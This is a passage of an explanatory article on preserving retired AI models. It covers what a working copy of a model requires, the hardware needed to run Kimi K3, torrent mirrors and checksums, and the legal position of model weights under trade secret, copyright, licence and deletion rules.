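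OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well, because they keep most of their AI models closed but still signed. They signed only after their absence had drawn attention, and signing committed them to nothing. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models also goes against Anthropic's immediate interest, because a ban would, as he acknowledges, shield American companies from competition. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation have supported open software since long before AI chips were profitable.

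Business interests therefore predict most of the positions, but they are a poor guide to which arguments are right. For example, both sides accept that nobody can recall published weights, even though this helps Anthropic's case more than Nvidia's.

### Concentrated power and lock-in

The signers' strongest argument against proprietary control may be that it gives a few companies too much power over everyone who depends on AI. If most of the economy runs on three or four closed models, a fault or price rise at one company affects thousands of others. Its customers also can't easily leave, a problem economists call lock-in, because they have tailored their prompts and software to its model and may have paid for fine-tuning that they can't take elsewhere.

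In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. The next day, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and cited the shutdown as proof that nobody could rely on American models.

Defenders of closed models can answer that customers can still choose among several companies, and that a few accountable developers are easier to regulate than millions of anonymous users. They can also point out that open weights shift some of the dependence to hosting companies and the few manufacturers that supply their chips. Even at four bits per weight, K3 would fill 18 chips of 80 gigabytes each, so most users would still need a host. But customers of an open model can change hosts and keep the same model, while customers of a closed model can do so only as long as its developer permits it.

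Amodei also fears concentrated power, but in the hands of authoritarian governments. A government could control a few closed developers more easily than many hosts, so measures against one danger could worsen the other.

Publishing the weights of retired models would reduce lock-in more than it would reduce concentrated power. A company that had built its software around GPT-4o could keep using the model through any host willing to run it, whatever OpenAI decided. But the most capable models would still belong to the few companies that can afford to train them.

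## What it takes to copy a model and run it later

A company moving a withdrawn model to another host needs a complete copy and a machine that can run it. The weights are the only part nobody can recreate, but they can't run on their own. Kimi K3 is a useful example because it is one of the largest models anyone may download, and Moonshot has documented what is needed to run it.

### The parts of a usable copy

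A weight file contains named grids of numbers but no instructions for using them. Those instructions are in other files and programs.

| Part | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | There is no model, and retraining would produce a different one |
| Architecture code and settings | Define the calculations and their order | The weights don't load, or the output is nonsense |
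| Tokenizer | Turns text into token numbers and back | Nobody knows which number stands for which word |
| Inference software | Loads the weights onto chips and generates replies | Someone has to write a replacement |
| Suitable hardware | Holds the weights and does the arithmetic | The model runs very slowly or not at all |
| System instructions and tools | Turn the model into a particular chat product | The model replies, but not as the product did |

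The architecture code is especially important for K3 because Moonshot changed the standard design. K3's model card, the description that comes with the files, shows that 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, the company's own form of attention. Programs written for ordinary models can't run those layers, so Moonshot contributed code to vLLM, a free program that many hosts use. Moonshot opened K3 as a service on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and used the time between to work with hosts and programmers on the software. If all that code disappeared, a skilled programmer could probably rewrite it from Moonshot's technical report.

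A lost tokenizer would be harder to replace. K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens. Suppose "river" is token 48,213. The weights include a list of numbers for token 48,213, but nothing in them links that token to the word "river". Someone might work out part of the vocabulary by experiment, but it would be much easier to save the tokenizer, which is tiny compared with the weights.

Failures that produce no error message are more worrying. K3 writes out its reasoning before it replies, and in a long conversation the software has to send that reasoning back to it with each new message. In the model card's example, a user asks for three random numbers. K3's reasoning lists five, and its reply gives three. It can name the other two later only if it receives that earlier reasoning. Moonshot warns that without this the quality of K3's output may become "highly unstable". A historian who ran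 an intact copy of the weights on software that left out the reasoning could easily blame the model for the poor results.

System instructions can cause the same kind of mistake. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, wanted to record ChatGPT's usual style through OpenAI's API, which doesn't add ChatGPT's instructions, so they used a leaked copy. They then asked the model to continue a series of texts. When they put the request to continue before each text, the model often refused and wrote only about half as much as they wanted, so they moved the request to the end. People who want GPT-4o back as they knew it would need ChatGPT's instructions from that time, as well as their saved conversations and whatever ChatGPT had stored about them.

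### The size of the file and the machine

The size of a weight file follows from the number of weights and the bits used for each:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot's announcement. They would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Moonshot trained K3 to work at 4 bits and published it at that precision. The 4-bit file is therefore the original, and converting it to 16 bits would quadruple its size without recovering any detail.

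The real download is somewhat larger. One user's copy on Hugging Face consists of 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each, or 1.63 terabytes in total. K3's number format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the calculated size to 1.49 terabytes. The other 0.14 terabytes presumably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

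The smallest number of chips that can hold the model is the file size divided by the memory of one chip, rounded up. Here are the results for three Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Memory | Weights at exactly 4 bits (1.4 TB) | Actual download (1.63 TB) | Weights at 16 bits (5.6 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 18 | 21 | 70 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 10 | 12 | 40 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 5 | 6 | 20 |

Data-centre servers often contain eight of these chips. One B300 server could hold K3 and have about 670 gigabytes left for the working memory that conversations need. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, but that advice is for hosts with many customers. Most of K3's layers each contain 896 small networks, called experts, and use only 16 for each token. K3 therefore uses just 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time, but it needs different ones for each token, so all of them must be quickly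 accessible. Spreading the experts over many closely linked chips lets a host answer many people at once and keep the chips busy.

A patient researcher could manage with much less hardware. For every token, the machine has to read 104 billion weights, which take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A server that held K3 in two terabytes of ordinary memory and read it at 500 gigabytes a second could produce at most about ten tokens a second. A cheaper computer that read the weights from a fast solid-state disk at seven gigabytes a second would need more than seven seconds per token, or about an hour for a 500-token reply. That would be far too slow for conversation, but a historian with a few dozen questions could tolerate it.

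A disk to hold K3's files might cost about $100, but renting two servers with eight H200 chips each would cost about $18 to $60 an hour at the prices used earlier for Claude Opus 3. Moonshot can charge $15 per million output tokens, or less than a cent for a 500-token reply, because many customers share the same chips. If every host dropped K3, a single user would have to pay for both servers.

### Mirrors, checksums and magnet links

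CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, names Hugging Face and ModelScope as the two largest sources of AI model files. Volunteers protect models against removal by making mirrors, which are copies of the files that should be kept with a different host. On Hugging Face's *backups* page, volunteers have collected 15 models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, but the copies are stored on Hugging Face itself. The volunteers ask the company not to delete the collection and say it shouldn't take up extra storage, because the site's storage system avoids keeping duplicates. The copies may survive if a developer deletes the originals, but they would be no help if Hugging Face closed.

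Peer-to-peer sharing doesn't depend on one website. A magnet link contains a fingerprint of a set of files. The downloader's program uses this fingerprint to find other computers that have the files, collects different pieces from different computers, and checks each piece. It can then pass the pieces on to others. People who keep sharing a complete copy are called seeders.

Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* applies this method to models from Hugging Face. The site lists more than 669,000 eligible models and focuses on those under the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which allow copying. K3 has its own licence, so it may not qualify. Visitors can download and share models without an account.

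Pirate Face claims in its site title that its links "can never be taken down", but its own figures give little support for this. A mock-up on the home page shows a model with 1,240 seeders, while the real models listed there have between one and nine. Qwen3.8-27B, a popular model of 56 gigabytes, has seven (the formula above gives 54 gigabytes for 27 billion weights at 16 bits). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 765 gigabytes, has one. A volunteer uploading at 20 megabits a second over a home connection would need three and a half days to send one full copy of it.

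Pirate Face also depends on Hugging Face. A model must be on Hugging Face before anyone can submit it, and downloaders can fetch the files from there as well as from seeders. If Hugging Face removed a model, the seeders would have to supply everything, and the network could fail even if it works well today.

If nobody keeps sharing a file, the magnet link still exists but leads to nothing, because it contains only a fingerprint. Even seven seeders may not be enough. Suppose each has a 30% chance of giving up in any year and nobody replaces them. The chance that a particular seeder is still there after five years is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the chance that all seven have gone is

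(1 − 0.7⁵)^7 ≈ 28%

With one seeder, the chance of loss is 83%. The real risk could be higher, because volunteers often lose interest in an old model at the same time, or lower, if news of a removal attracts new seeders. Libraries or universities that promised to keep sharing particular files would be much more dependable than volunteers.

Pirate Face publishes the SHA-256 checksum that Hugging Face lists for each file, a fingerprint of the kind used in proof of retention. The downloader recomputes the checksum from the downloaded file, and if the two match, the file is almost certainly identical to the one on Hugging Face. This protects people who download from strangers only if the published checksum comes from a source they trust, because someone who altered a model could publish a matching checksum for the altered file. Anyone saving a model should also save the official checksums while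 the original page still exists.

A match doesn't establish the quality or safety of the original, or whether the developer served the same version to its customers. It also doesn't show that the copy includes a working tokenizer and code, unless the archivist checks those files too. The best test of a complete copy is to load the model on a computer disconnected from the internet and compare its replies with some saved from the original.

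People should also run the checksum themselves instead of trusting a green tick. One of Pirate Face's mock-ups shows a "verified" 6.7-gigabyte file with a placeholder checksum that looks real but belongs to the word "test".

### The sale of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models, for $12.93 billion. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, according to Fortune (2026).

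The announcement led some people to recommend making private copies. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* reports that the publication Popular AI advised developers in September to keep important models on their own computers. In November the technology blogger Da7em told people to download the models they cared about "while you still can". He predicted that Hugging Face would shut down if Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia's board had just announced an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, but it also expressed confidence in him.

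Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied to Da7em, "We're not going anywhere!" Nvidia has promised that the site will stay open to models from every developer and that using it won't require Nvidia's chips. According to The Next Web (2026), the founders are staying, and Delangue has said they sold because the platform needed more computing power and support.

Da7em gave no good evidence for a shutdown, and Nvidia has a strong reason to avoid one, because people who run open models buy its chips. Subtle favouritism towards those chips is more likely. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Eric Hartford, creator of the open-weight model Dolphin. He calls Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many programs use to load models, "the gatekeeper for model releases", and expects Nvidia's ownership to give Hugging Face a reason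 to favour Nvidia's hardware. If he is right, old models would stay online but might become harder to run on other companies' chips.

People who worry about the sale also point to a modified version of GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed for breaking its content policy. Hive Security, which drew attention to the case in October, stressed that nothing linked the removal to Nvidia. Nvidia didn't own the site at the time. The models that Da7em recommended downloading in November still included the original GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published on 25 August according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The case shows that Hugging Face can remove a model against its uploader's wishes, but it could do that long before the sale.

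The advice to keep copies is sensible even if the predictions are wrong. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out that Nvidia's promises are only statements in a blog post, and that Hugging Face's download software uses the site's own address by default. If the site went offline, programs that fetch models from it by name would stop working until someone gave them another address. A company that relies on a model can avoid this by keeping the files on its own disks.

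Da7em recommends saving 4-bit quantised versions because they are smaller, which is fine for somebody who just wants a usable model. An archivist should save the developer's original files where possible, because quantising permanently loses detail and a smaller version can be made from the originals later.

### Why outsiders can't copy a closed model

None of these methods works for GPT-4o or a retired Claude model, because the API returns only replies and no outsider has ever received the weights file. Without that file, volunteers can't mirror the model or compute a checksum.

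Nobody can work out the weights by collecting enough replies either, because different sets of weights can produce identical output. For example, a programmer could swap two units inside a layer, along with all their connections, and get a different file that behaves in exactly the same way. Even a record of the replies to every possible prompt would therefore not identify the original file, and a real record covers only a tiny share of those prompts.

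An outsider could get a closed model's weights only if the developer handed them over or somebody leaked or stole them. Developers guard against theft by limiting which staff and machines can access the files and by watching for unusual transfers. These precautions also stop well-meaning archivists, so people who want to preserve a closed model without its developer's help have to settle for a record of what it said or an imitation of it.

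### Recordings of closed models

Milička and colleagues, linguists at Charles University in Prague, have built one of the more careful records of model output. They took 500 English and 676 Czech texts written by people, gave the first 500 words of each to a model, and asked it to continue. They kept the rest of each text so that others could compare human and machine writing. The collection covers 13 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3 Opus.

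They recorded most models at two temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, the software picks each token according to the model's own probabilities, and as T approaches 0 it almost always picks the token with the highest score. Where a company's API allowed it, the researchers also saved the probabilities of the chosen tokens and of some alternatives. A later reader can then see, for instance, that a model wrote "happy" but gave "sad" nearly the same probability.

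The researchers concentrated on closed models because people can store an open one and run it again later. They started in the spring of 2024, too late to record the original GPT-3 from 2020, which they call "probably lost forever". They did record davinci-002, a later OpenAI model that works in much the same way, before it too disappeared. OpenAI may still have the original GPT-3's weights, but outside researchers can't use the model unless the company releases them or restores access.

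Recordings cost very little to keep. The English part contains 27 million tokens, about 100 megabytes of text, and will remain readable without special chips or software. It is good evidence of the words these models used most, their sentence lengths and their grammar.

But a recording can't show how a model would have answered a new question. The AI Brown corpus consists of text continuations, so it can't show how GPT-4o replied to someone who wanted to stop taking their medication. A single recorded reply also shows little about how often a model behaved in a certain way. If a model gave dangerous advice in 1% of its replies to a prompt, a recording of one reply would miss it 99% of the time. People who want to record a closed model before it is withdrawn should therefore include sensitive questions and ask each one many times.

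### Imitations of GPT-4o

Some campaigners hope to recreate GPT-4o with an open model. In *999*, an update to her petition three days before the retirement, Damore (2026) announced plans for "emotionally attuned" assistants that people could run at home. She promised guides, templates and a voice interface, and wrote that campaigners had "preserved the hum" of GPT-4o. However, she did not announce a model trained to imitate GPT-4o or report any comparison with it.

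Templates can change an open model's tone and give it a familiar name and information about its user. They don't change its weights, so the model keeps its own knowledge, blind spots and tendencies. It may follow a template's instructions for a while and then return to its usual style.

Fine-tuning an open model on saved GPT-4o conversations would probably produce a better imitation. The model would learn GPT-4o's typical phrases and how it tended to respond in situations like those in the conversations. In other situations, it would fall back on its earlier training. Somebody who misses a companion might be satisfied, especially if the training text came from their own chats. But a researcher who wanted to know how GPT-4o handled a rare emergency could get a convincing answer that GPT-4o would never have given. The imitation would also be useless for studying GPT-4o's internal activity,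 because its weights come from another model. Kimi K3's habit of calling itself Claude shows how easily a model can pick up another model's name from text without becoming that model.

Makers of an imitation could test it by keeping some of the saved conversations out of its training. They would give the imitation the prompts from those conversations and ask people who knew GPT-4o well to pick the real reply from each pair. If the judges chose correctly only about half the time, they couldn't tell the two apart on those prompts. The result would apply only to similar prompts, so the test would need plenty of arguments, technical questions and conversations about distress as well as friendly chat.

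Anyone who wants to copy GPT-4o by training another model on its replies would need to collect any new replies while OpenAI still offers it to developers, and check whether OpenAI's terms allow this training. If the reported shutdown date of 14 January 2027 is right, only saved replies will be available for training or comparison after that.

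## Who owns model weights, and when copying them is lawful

A developer owns the disks that hold its model's weights, but to stop people copying the weights elsewhere it has to rely on trade secrecy, copyright and contract. Trade secrecy protects a closed model well until the weights become public. Copyright may not cover weights, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. An archive's legal position therefore depends mostly on how it got its copy.

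### Trade secrets

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it and it has actual or potential economic value because others don't know it and can't easily discover it by honest means. An EU directive of the same year has nearly the same test, which the UK kept after Brexit. Closed weights seem to meet it, since they cost a great deal to produce and developers guard them closely, though the law blog Written Description (2025) says only that they are "potentially" trade secrets.

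Retiring a model doesn't end trade secret protection for its weights, because the weights only need to have potential value. OpenAI still sells products built on a base model similar to GPT-4o, so it could easily argue that GPT-4o's weights would help a rival. Anthropic would find that harder to show for Claude 1.

Competitors may still train a similar model independently, or reverse-engineer a product they have lawfully bought. Whether distillation counts as reverse engineering is unsettled. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* points out that it can look more like extracting something the owner deliberately kept back. In the EU, a valid contract can also prohibit reverse engineering, so a developer's terms of service matter more there.

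Someone who leaks weights can be liable, and so can anyone who downloads the file with reason to know it was stolen. But information that becomes generally known is no longer a trade secret. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an injunction against republishing DeCSS, a program that revealed the film industry's method of scrambling DVDs, because so many people had already copied it. Weights might take longer to lose protection. If two volunteers are sharing a two-terabyte file that few people can run, the developer can argue that its competitors don't generally have it and ask a court to stop the sharing.

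A developer that publishes its weights permanently loses trade secret protection for them, though not for the training data and methods it keeps secret. Depositing a copy of unpublished weights with an escrow agent or archive preserves the protection, provided the recipient promises confidentiality and secures the file.

### Whether weights have an author

American copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the blogger Ham records. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about model weights, which it says are unlikely to have copyright because they come from training and not from a human author. It says a patent is unlikely too, since bare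 numbers can't be patented.

Developers could reply that people direct the training by choosing the architecture, selecting the text, deciding when to stop and discarding results they dislike. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) accepts that such high-level control might be enough for authorship, but notes that the outcome is often unpredictable and impossible to interpret. A photographer also lets a machine make the image, but chooses the view it will record, whereas engineers don't know beforehand what any particular weight should be.

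Kluwer describes the function of weights as a harder obstacle to copyright protection. Copyright protects a particular way of expressing something. A programmer can write a sorting routine in many ways, so the choice between them can be creative. A weight of 0.0173 leaves no such choice, because a different number would change what the model does.

British law is more favourable to developers. When a computer generates a literary or artistic work without a human author, the copyright belongs to whoever made the arrangements needed to create it, and lasts 50 years. To claim this copyright, a developer would first have to persuade a court that a model's weights, which are arrays of numbers, are an original literary work. The government has also consulted on abolishing the rule.

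The EU gives database makers a separate 15-year right if they invest heavily in collecting, checking or presenting the contents. Kluwer Copyright Blog questions whether weights have the systematic arrangement a database needs, though the EU's Court of Justice has held that even a topographical map can qualify. The same court ruled in 2004 that money spent on creating data doesn't count, which is a problem for developers because training creates the weights. American developers also can't claim the right because it is limited to makers based in the EU.

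No court appears to have decided whether copyright protects model weights. Meta treated them as protected in March 2023, when it sent GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for downloading leaked weights of its language model LLaMA. GitHub removed the tool, and no judge ruled on Meta's claim. Copying the code and documentation that accompany a model is riskier for archivists, because people wrote them and copyright often protects them.

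### Service terms and open-weight licences

The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* describes contract drafting as "the last real line of defence" for weights. Contracts are also the main legal obstacle for people who want to imitate GPT-4o. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' replies to develop competing models. It is debatable whether an assistant that one person runs at home competes with ChatGPT. A user who breaches the terms could lose their account or face a claim for damages, but a breach isn't normally a crime. The terms don't bind someone who never accepted them, such as a programmer who trains a model on conversations that other people saved.

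Open-weight licences differ a great deal. Apache 2.0 and MIT require little more than including the licence notice with each copy. Apache's permission is irrevocable, so people who had downloaded WizardLM 2 under that licence could probably repost it lawfully after Microsoft withdrew it. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU.

In *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley advises organisations to confirm that a licence permits fine-tuning and redistribution of the resulting weights. Cooley adds that the idea of a derivative work comes from disputes over creative works, so how it applies to models depends on the facts of each case.

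An archivist should save the licence along with the model. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten deleted the MIT licence file from a model it had built on DeepSeek V3. The MIT licence requires anyone who passes on a copy to include its notice, and someone who had copied only Rakuten's version would not have that notice.

If copyright does not cover weights, an open-weight licence can bind people only as a contract. Someone who received the files from a third party and accepted no terms might be free to ignore the licence's limits. An archive would be unwise to rely on this while the copyright question is unsettled.

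### An employee who takes a copy

An OpenAI engineer who copied GPT-4o's weights to a private disk, fearing that the company would delete the model, would probably be committing misappropriation even if nobody else ever saw the file. The engineer would almost certainly have signed a confidentiality agreement, and good motives are no defence to a civil claim.

Motives matter more in a criminal case. Stealing a trade secret can bring up to ten years in a US federal prison, but prosecutors must prove that the accused intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. An engineer who left the disk in a drawer could contest this more easily than one who posted the weights online, because posting them would let other companies sell access to the model.

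An engineer's liability for computer misuse depends on how they gained access to the weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not broken the federal hacking law. His purpose was improper, but he was entitled to use the database. An engineer whose job included opening the weights might have the same defence, but one who borrowed a colleague's password would not.

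In Britain, an employee needs consent for each kind of access. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords ruled that permission to view some customer accounts didn't extend to others. EU law requires member states to punish unauthorised access, at least in serious cases where the person gets past a security measure.

Whistleblower protection would probably not help someone who publishes a retired model's weights. US law shields people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Retiring a model is normally legal, and uploading it to Hugging Face isn't a confidential report. California also protects staff who assess catastrophic risks and report a specific danger, but few retirements would present one. Under EU rules, a whistleblower can escape liability for obtaining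 the reported information unless obtaining it was a crime. British law mainly protects workers from dismissal and other retaliation, and doesn't cover a disclosure that is a crime.

The engineer would have a better case if OpenAI were about to delete the weights to keep them from a court. Reporting that plan, with the emails that proved it, could qualify for protection. But a judge could then order OpenAI to keep the weights, so the engineer still wouldn't need to take them.

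### What archives may copy, and the comparison with games

Libraries can copy works to preserve them, but only works they already have. In the United States, they may make as many as three preservation copies of an unpublished work. They may also copy a published work to replace one that is damaged, lost or in an obsolete format, if they can't buy another at a fair price. Since 2019, EU law has let libraries, museums and archives make preservation copies of anything permanently in their collections, even if a contract forbids it. British law has a similar exception, with more conditions.

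These rules would help a library move an open-weight model to new disks. They don't entitle it to a copy of GPT-4o, because a ChatGPT subscription doesn't put a copy in the library's collection. The rules are exceptions only to copyright, so they are no defence if the developer sues over a trade secret. If weights aren't protected by copyright, the library doesn't need an exception to copy them.

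American law generally forbids people to bypass technical protection on copyrighted works, but every three years the government grants exemptions. One lets libraries and archives bypass it to preserve software that they acquired lawfully and that is no longer reasonably available to buy. Even if weights count as software, this exemption would at most let an archive unlock an encrypted disk that a developer had given it, not break into the developer's servers.

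Game preservation has an advantage that AI preservation lacks, because buyers already hold part of the product. When Ubisoft shut down the online racing game *The Crew* in 2024, buyers could no longer play it, but they still had its roads, cars and much of its code on their own machines. Fans later built a substitute for the missing server. GPT-4o's users have no part of the model, only records of what it produced. More than a million EU citizens have since signed the Stop Killing Games campaign's call for a law requiring publishers to leave games playable. A similar law for AI would demand much more, because a developer would have to hand over the whole model or keep it running.

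American museums may bypass the online check of a buyer's right to play in some abandoned games. If the game's server did more than run that check, the museum must also lawfully have the server's code. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend letting researchers use preserved games remotely. Under similar rules, a model archive could keep a working copy, but most people would have to travel to use it.

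### Copyrighted works inside the weights

Even if nobody has copyright in the weights themselves, a songwriter or novelist may have copyright in something the weights contain. Mondaq's *Verbatim Recall in LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on Haruki Murakami's novels. The model then reproduced passages by unrelated authors, in some cases more than 80% of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had the same effect, but fine-tuning on synthetic text did not.

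Most likely, the original training had left these books in the weights and fine-tuning made them easier to extract. OpenAI can control who fine-tunes GPT-4o on its servers. If it published the weights, anyone with the hardware could do what the researchers did.

Courts in Munich and London, ruling within a week of each other, reached opposite conclusions on whether a finished model contains copies of the works it was trained on.

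| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Regional Court Munich I, 11 November 2025 | High Court, London, 4 November 2025 |
| Model | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both closed | Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download |
| Works | Nine authors' song lyrics | Photographs |
| Evidence of copying | Simple prompts produced the lyrics nearly word for word | No comparable evidence before the court |
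| Are the weights a copy? | Yes, of those lyrics | No |

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, showed a Munich court that ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics without using the internet. The judges concluded that the model must contain the lyrics. They exist there only as probability values, but as Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains, the judges treated these as a reproduction "in any form", which EU law covers. OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception, which permits copying for automated analysis. The judges held that the exception didn't cover lasting copies, according to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*.

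Getty, a photo agency, had to drop its claim about the training of Stable Diffusion because it couldn't show that any of the training took place in Britain. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* attributes this partly to Stability's limited record-keeping. Getty still argued that bringing the weights into the country was like importing pirated goods. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible file could be an "article" under the import rules, but held that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" (quoted in IRIS Merlin, 2026).

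Osler's *German and U.K. courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* attributes part of the difference to evidence. Getty gave the court no evidence comparable to the lyrics that ChatGPT had repeated. A model may retain a famous song almost exactly and keep only general features of most photographs, so both judgments could be right about their facts. But Smith described weights as purely the product of learned patterns, which is hard to reconcile with the Munich ruling.

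*Copyright in Formaldehyde*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, objects that GEMA proved only what ChatGPT could be made to write, and that the judges inferred from this that the model contained copies. That inference is reasonable for long passages. A compressed music file is also a copy, even though it contains no recognisable song until software decodes it. The comparison is weaker when a model needs an elaborate prompt or gets many words wrong.

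The Munich court repeated its reasoning on 31 July 2026 in a case about six songs and the music generator Suno. Judge Elke Schwager said copyright couldn't disappear between training on a song and playing back a recognisable version, according to dpa-AFX's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung*. That judgment wasn't final either.

Both earlier rulings went to appeal. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, as MME (2026) reports, and the case had no final decision when the Suno judgment came out, according to cash.ch's *Deutsches Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*. Getty obtained permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". It argues that the term doesn't require an actual copy, as Tobitt (2025) reports. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026, but no ruling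 appears to be public yet.

The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. Its first generative-AI case is a dispute between a Hungarian publisher and Google. On 3 November, one of the court's independent advisers recommended that it reject the questions about training as hypothetical (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he added a provisional view that the text-and-data-mining exception permits training in principle, if the developer had lawful access and the owner hadn't opted out. His opinion isn't binding, and even if the court adopts it, permission to train on a song may not cover keeping a reproducible copy in the finished model.

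American courts have focused on whether training is fair use, a rule that permits some copying without permission. Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026) describes what appears to be the first federal appeals ruling on this question. ROSS, which had trained a legal research tool on summaries from its competitor Westlaw, lost the case. A non-commercial archive would have a better claim to fair use because it wouldn't compete with the works it held, but the ruling doesn't establish whether weights contain copies.

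The Munich ruling is the more troublesome one for preservation. The court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says that developers might comply by adding filters and retraining later versions, since removing works from an existing model is difficult. But filters only block replies and don't change the weights. If the weights count as a copy, a retired GPT-4o stored in Germany could infringe even if nobody runs it.

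### Orders to delete and duties to keep

A regulator can make a company destroy a model built on data the company had no right to use. In 2021, a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures, along with some of the pictures. The European Data Protection Board has said that national authorities may order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data. American courts can also order the destruction of copies that infringe copyright, but Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy pirated book files, not its Claude models.

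Such orders take away the benefit of breaking the law, which a fine might not do. They also remove any chance of studying what the model did. Anthropic's preservation promise wouldn't protect a model under such an order, because the company makes an exception for legal duties to delete.

Litigation can stop a company from deleting files. In the United States, a company must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a judge can punish it for destroying that evidence. English and EU law have their own rules. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright case between the *New York Times* and OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversation logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not cover weights, and the duty to save new logs ended in September.

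GPT-4o's weights are probably relevant evidence in the lawsuits over its alleged harms, because an expert may want to test how often the model gives dangerous replies. If so, OpenAI can't lawfully delete them while those cases last. But it owes this duty to the courts and the parties, so it doesn't have to let the public use the model, and it could delete the weights once the last case ends.

An obligation to delete a model's weights can conflict with an obligation to preserve them as evidence. If a regulator orders a company to delete a model trained on stolen medical records while patients are suing over advice the model gave, immediate deletion would destroy the patients' evidence. A sensible order would let the company store the weights securely for the court's experts and delete them when the case is over.

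### An archive with three models

A university library might want to keep three models: an open-weight model under Apache 2.0, a hypothetical leaked copy of GPT-4o, and Claude 1, which in this example Anthropic has agreed to donate.

| | Openly licensed | Leaked | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it lawful to take a copy? | Yes, under the licence | Probably not, if the library has reason to know of the leak | Yes, under the agreement |
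| Is there still a trade secret? | Not in the weights | Probably, until the file is widely known | Yes, if the library keeps it confidential |
| Can the library copy it to new disks? | Yes | A preservation exception wouldn't cure the trade-secret problem | Yes, if the agreement allows it |
| Can outsiders use it? | Yes, and they may download it | Offering it would add to the library's liability | Only as the agreement allows |
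| Could other copyright owners object? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The library should take the open model first, because it needs no one's permission beyond the licence.

The risk of copying a leaked model depends partly on how its owner reacts. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a quantised model belonging to the French company. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and made light of it, suggesting only that the uploader credit Mistral. Meta, by contrast, sent takedown notices over LLaMA. A library can't count on a tolerant owner, so it should ask for permission before it downloads anything. Waiting until the weights are widely available would reduce the trade-secret risk, but by then the library's copy would be less necessary.

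For the donated model, the library's main task is to negotiate the agreement. It needs written permission to copy the files, run them, replace obsolete software and admit researchers, and the terms should bind any company that later buys Anthropic. The library should also ask for the tokenizer and the inference code. If the library is abroad, the transfer may need an export licence.

Anthropic could waive its own rights but not those of songwriters or novelists whose work the model can reproduce. The library should therefore ask Anthropic to cover the cost of any claims they bring. It should also choose the location of its servers carefully because, on the rulings so far, London would be a safer place to store the weights than Munich.

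## Export controls and the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic might need an export licence to give the weights of an unpublished model to a library abroad. In June 2026 the US government used the same export control laws to stop foreigners from using two models that had never left Anthropic's control.

### Nineteen days offline

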